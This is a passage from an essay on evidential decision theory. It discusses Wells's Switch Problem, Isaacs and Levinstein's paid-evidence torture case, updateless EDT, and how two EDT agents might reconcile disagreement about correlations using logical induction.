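In Wells's main case, the Switch Problem, one of two boxes, A and B, holds $100. Sue may take either box, and before choosing she may look at a red switch or a green switch, but not both. A very reliable predictor has forecast which box she will take and has used coin tosses to place the money and set the switches. If the forecast was A, four arrangements are equally likely:

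- the money is in A and both switches are on;
- the money is in A and only the green switch is on;
- the money is in B and only the green switch is on;
- the money is in B and both switches are off.

If the forecast was B, the arrangements are the same with A and B exchanged and red and green exchanged. The money is equally likely to be in the box Sue takes or in the other one, so before she looks, each box is worth $50. Afterwards, her choice is still evidence about the forecast, and the forecast affects what the switch indicates:

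| Sue sees | Value of taking A | Value of taking B |
|---|---|---|
| red on | $100 | $67 |
| red off | $33 | $0 |
| green on | $67 | $100 |
| green off | $0 | $33 |

Under EDT, Sue must take A if she looks at the red switch and B if she looks at the green one, whatever she sees, and she knows this in advance. Looking at either switch is also worth $50, so EDT permits either. Sue can therefore decide which box EDT will require her to take.

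Wells imagines that Sue has a duplicate, Lu, who speaks a different language and will share the winnings. Sue looks at the red switch and Lu at the green, and they start fighting over which box to take. They want the same thing and use the same decision rule, and both knew before looking that they would fight and which side each would take. Wells concludes that EDT manages "its own requirements" as well as the news. A CDT agent that is evenly split about which box it will take values both boxes at $50 after seeing either switch. If it thinks it is more likely to take one box than the other, seeing a switch may change which box it should take, but it can't predict the direction of that change.

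Sue loses no money on average by looking, so the complaint is only that EDT's advice is too easy to manipulate. Wells admits having no general proof that a sound theory must rule out such manipulation, and leaves readers to decide whether allowing it is a fault.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a case in which the agent does lose money. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a red or green light. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red.

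If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that he will be tortured. If he pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light that he rigged in the first, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that the probability of torture is then about 86.7%. Under EDT, he should pay a dollar for that improvement, although paying can't change how the coin landed.

Some theories of how to reason about one's own position in time would rule out this calculation if John could have the same experience twice. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore make one light bright and the other dim, in a random order, and their figures are for that version.

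The case depends on the same kind of link that leads an EDT agent to pay its copy. John's choice now is perfect evidence about his choice in the other round, and Isaacs and Levinstein note that a twin who would definitely make the same choice could replace the other round. They argue that the tickle defence can't help EDT, because what matters is what John actually chooses, not what he wants or believes beforehand. They allow that a ratifiability requirement would probably change EDT's advice, but reject such requirements because these sometimes rule out every act.

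They regard this as worse than paying $1 to avoid learning what is in Newcomb's opaque box, which EDT also recommends. The agent in Newcomb's problem pays to prevent a later choice that it already expects to regret, but John has no such choice ahead of him. He is like someone who pays a migraine-warning service to send extra false alarms so that each alarm is less worrying.

Defenders of EDT often point out that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Isaacs and Levinstein use the same kind of argument against EDT, since people who pay in John's position are tortured exactly as often as those who don't, and end up poorer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives another case where EDT predictably does worse than CDT, but thinks such comparisons show little, because for almost any two theories there are cases that favour each.

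Ahmed and Salow's principle explains why someone might decline to look, but John isn't deciding whether to look. An evidentialist could answer that EDT doesn't endorse self-deception. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that it wouldn't recommend taking a pill to believe that all is well, which is the sense of "ostrich" that Ahmed prefers. That seems a weak defence of paying the dollar. Updateless EDT gives a better answer. Before any light appears, the chance of torture is 50% whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse, so an updateless agent refuses. It would also cooperate with an exact copy, so an agent can reject John's bargain without giving up conditional probabilities.

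### Players who disagree about the correlation

Buying evidence is harder to arrange when the players start with different opinions. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that d is 0.5, Bob thinks there is a 50% chance, and both think d is 0.1 otherwise. If both press a button that reveals d, and then pay only if d is high, Alice expects to gain 5 cents and Bob 25 cents, before subtracting the price of the button. So both will press it if it costs less than 5 cents.

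Finnveden points out that Alice and Bob can do better by betting on the answer. If Alice pays when d is high and Bob pays when it is low, and they treat these as corresponding acts, Alice expects 17 cents and Bob still expects 25. Finnveden suspects this requires different priors, not just different evidence. Robert Aumann proved that agents with a common prior can't disagree once their opinions are common knowledge.

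Often there is no button. For example, two EDT agents might have to decide together whether to pay a third, whose program is too complex for either of them to run. One thinks the third agent is 90% likely to pay if the two of them pay and 30% likely if they don't, so d is 0.6. The other puts the figures at 50% and 40%, so d is 0.1. As with the two observers who disagreed about Alice and Bob, the third agent's actions may never show which of them was right.

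They could look for another plan whose value they agree on, or average their probabilities. An equal average gives a d of 0.35, barely enough to justify paying in the donation game. If they gave the sceptic twice as much weight, d would be about 0.27 and they would keep their money. So averaging only helps if they can say how much weight each opinion deserves.

One proposal is to compare the rules of thumb that produced the two opinions. A reasoner that doesn't know which act it will choose uses the same rules to estimate what would follow from each act, and those rules have a track record on other questions. The two agents can test the rules on many mathematical problems whose answers they can check, and give more weight to the ones that predict best. They then have to assume that rules that predict well on those problems will also predict well for the third agent.

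Logical induction, a formal model of learning about mathematics, suggests two ways to do this. In the model, simple programs called traders bet on mathematical statements, and the market prices serve as probabilities. The agents could each run a separate market and combine the most successful traders at the end. Or they could put all the traders into one market from the start, which takes much more computation but also shows how each trader performs against the other agents' traders. This comparison is useful because a trader may do well in a separate market only because its competitors there are weak.

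If the agents learn more, they again risk knowing too much, since they might discover what the third agent will do. A subtler problem is that the facts they need to learn a good rule for estimating the correlation might also reveal which of the two acts they will choose. They would then have to learn enough mathematics to judge the correlation well without using the part that settles their own decision, and no general method is known for separating that part from the rest.
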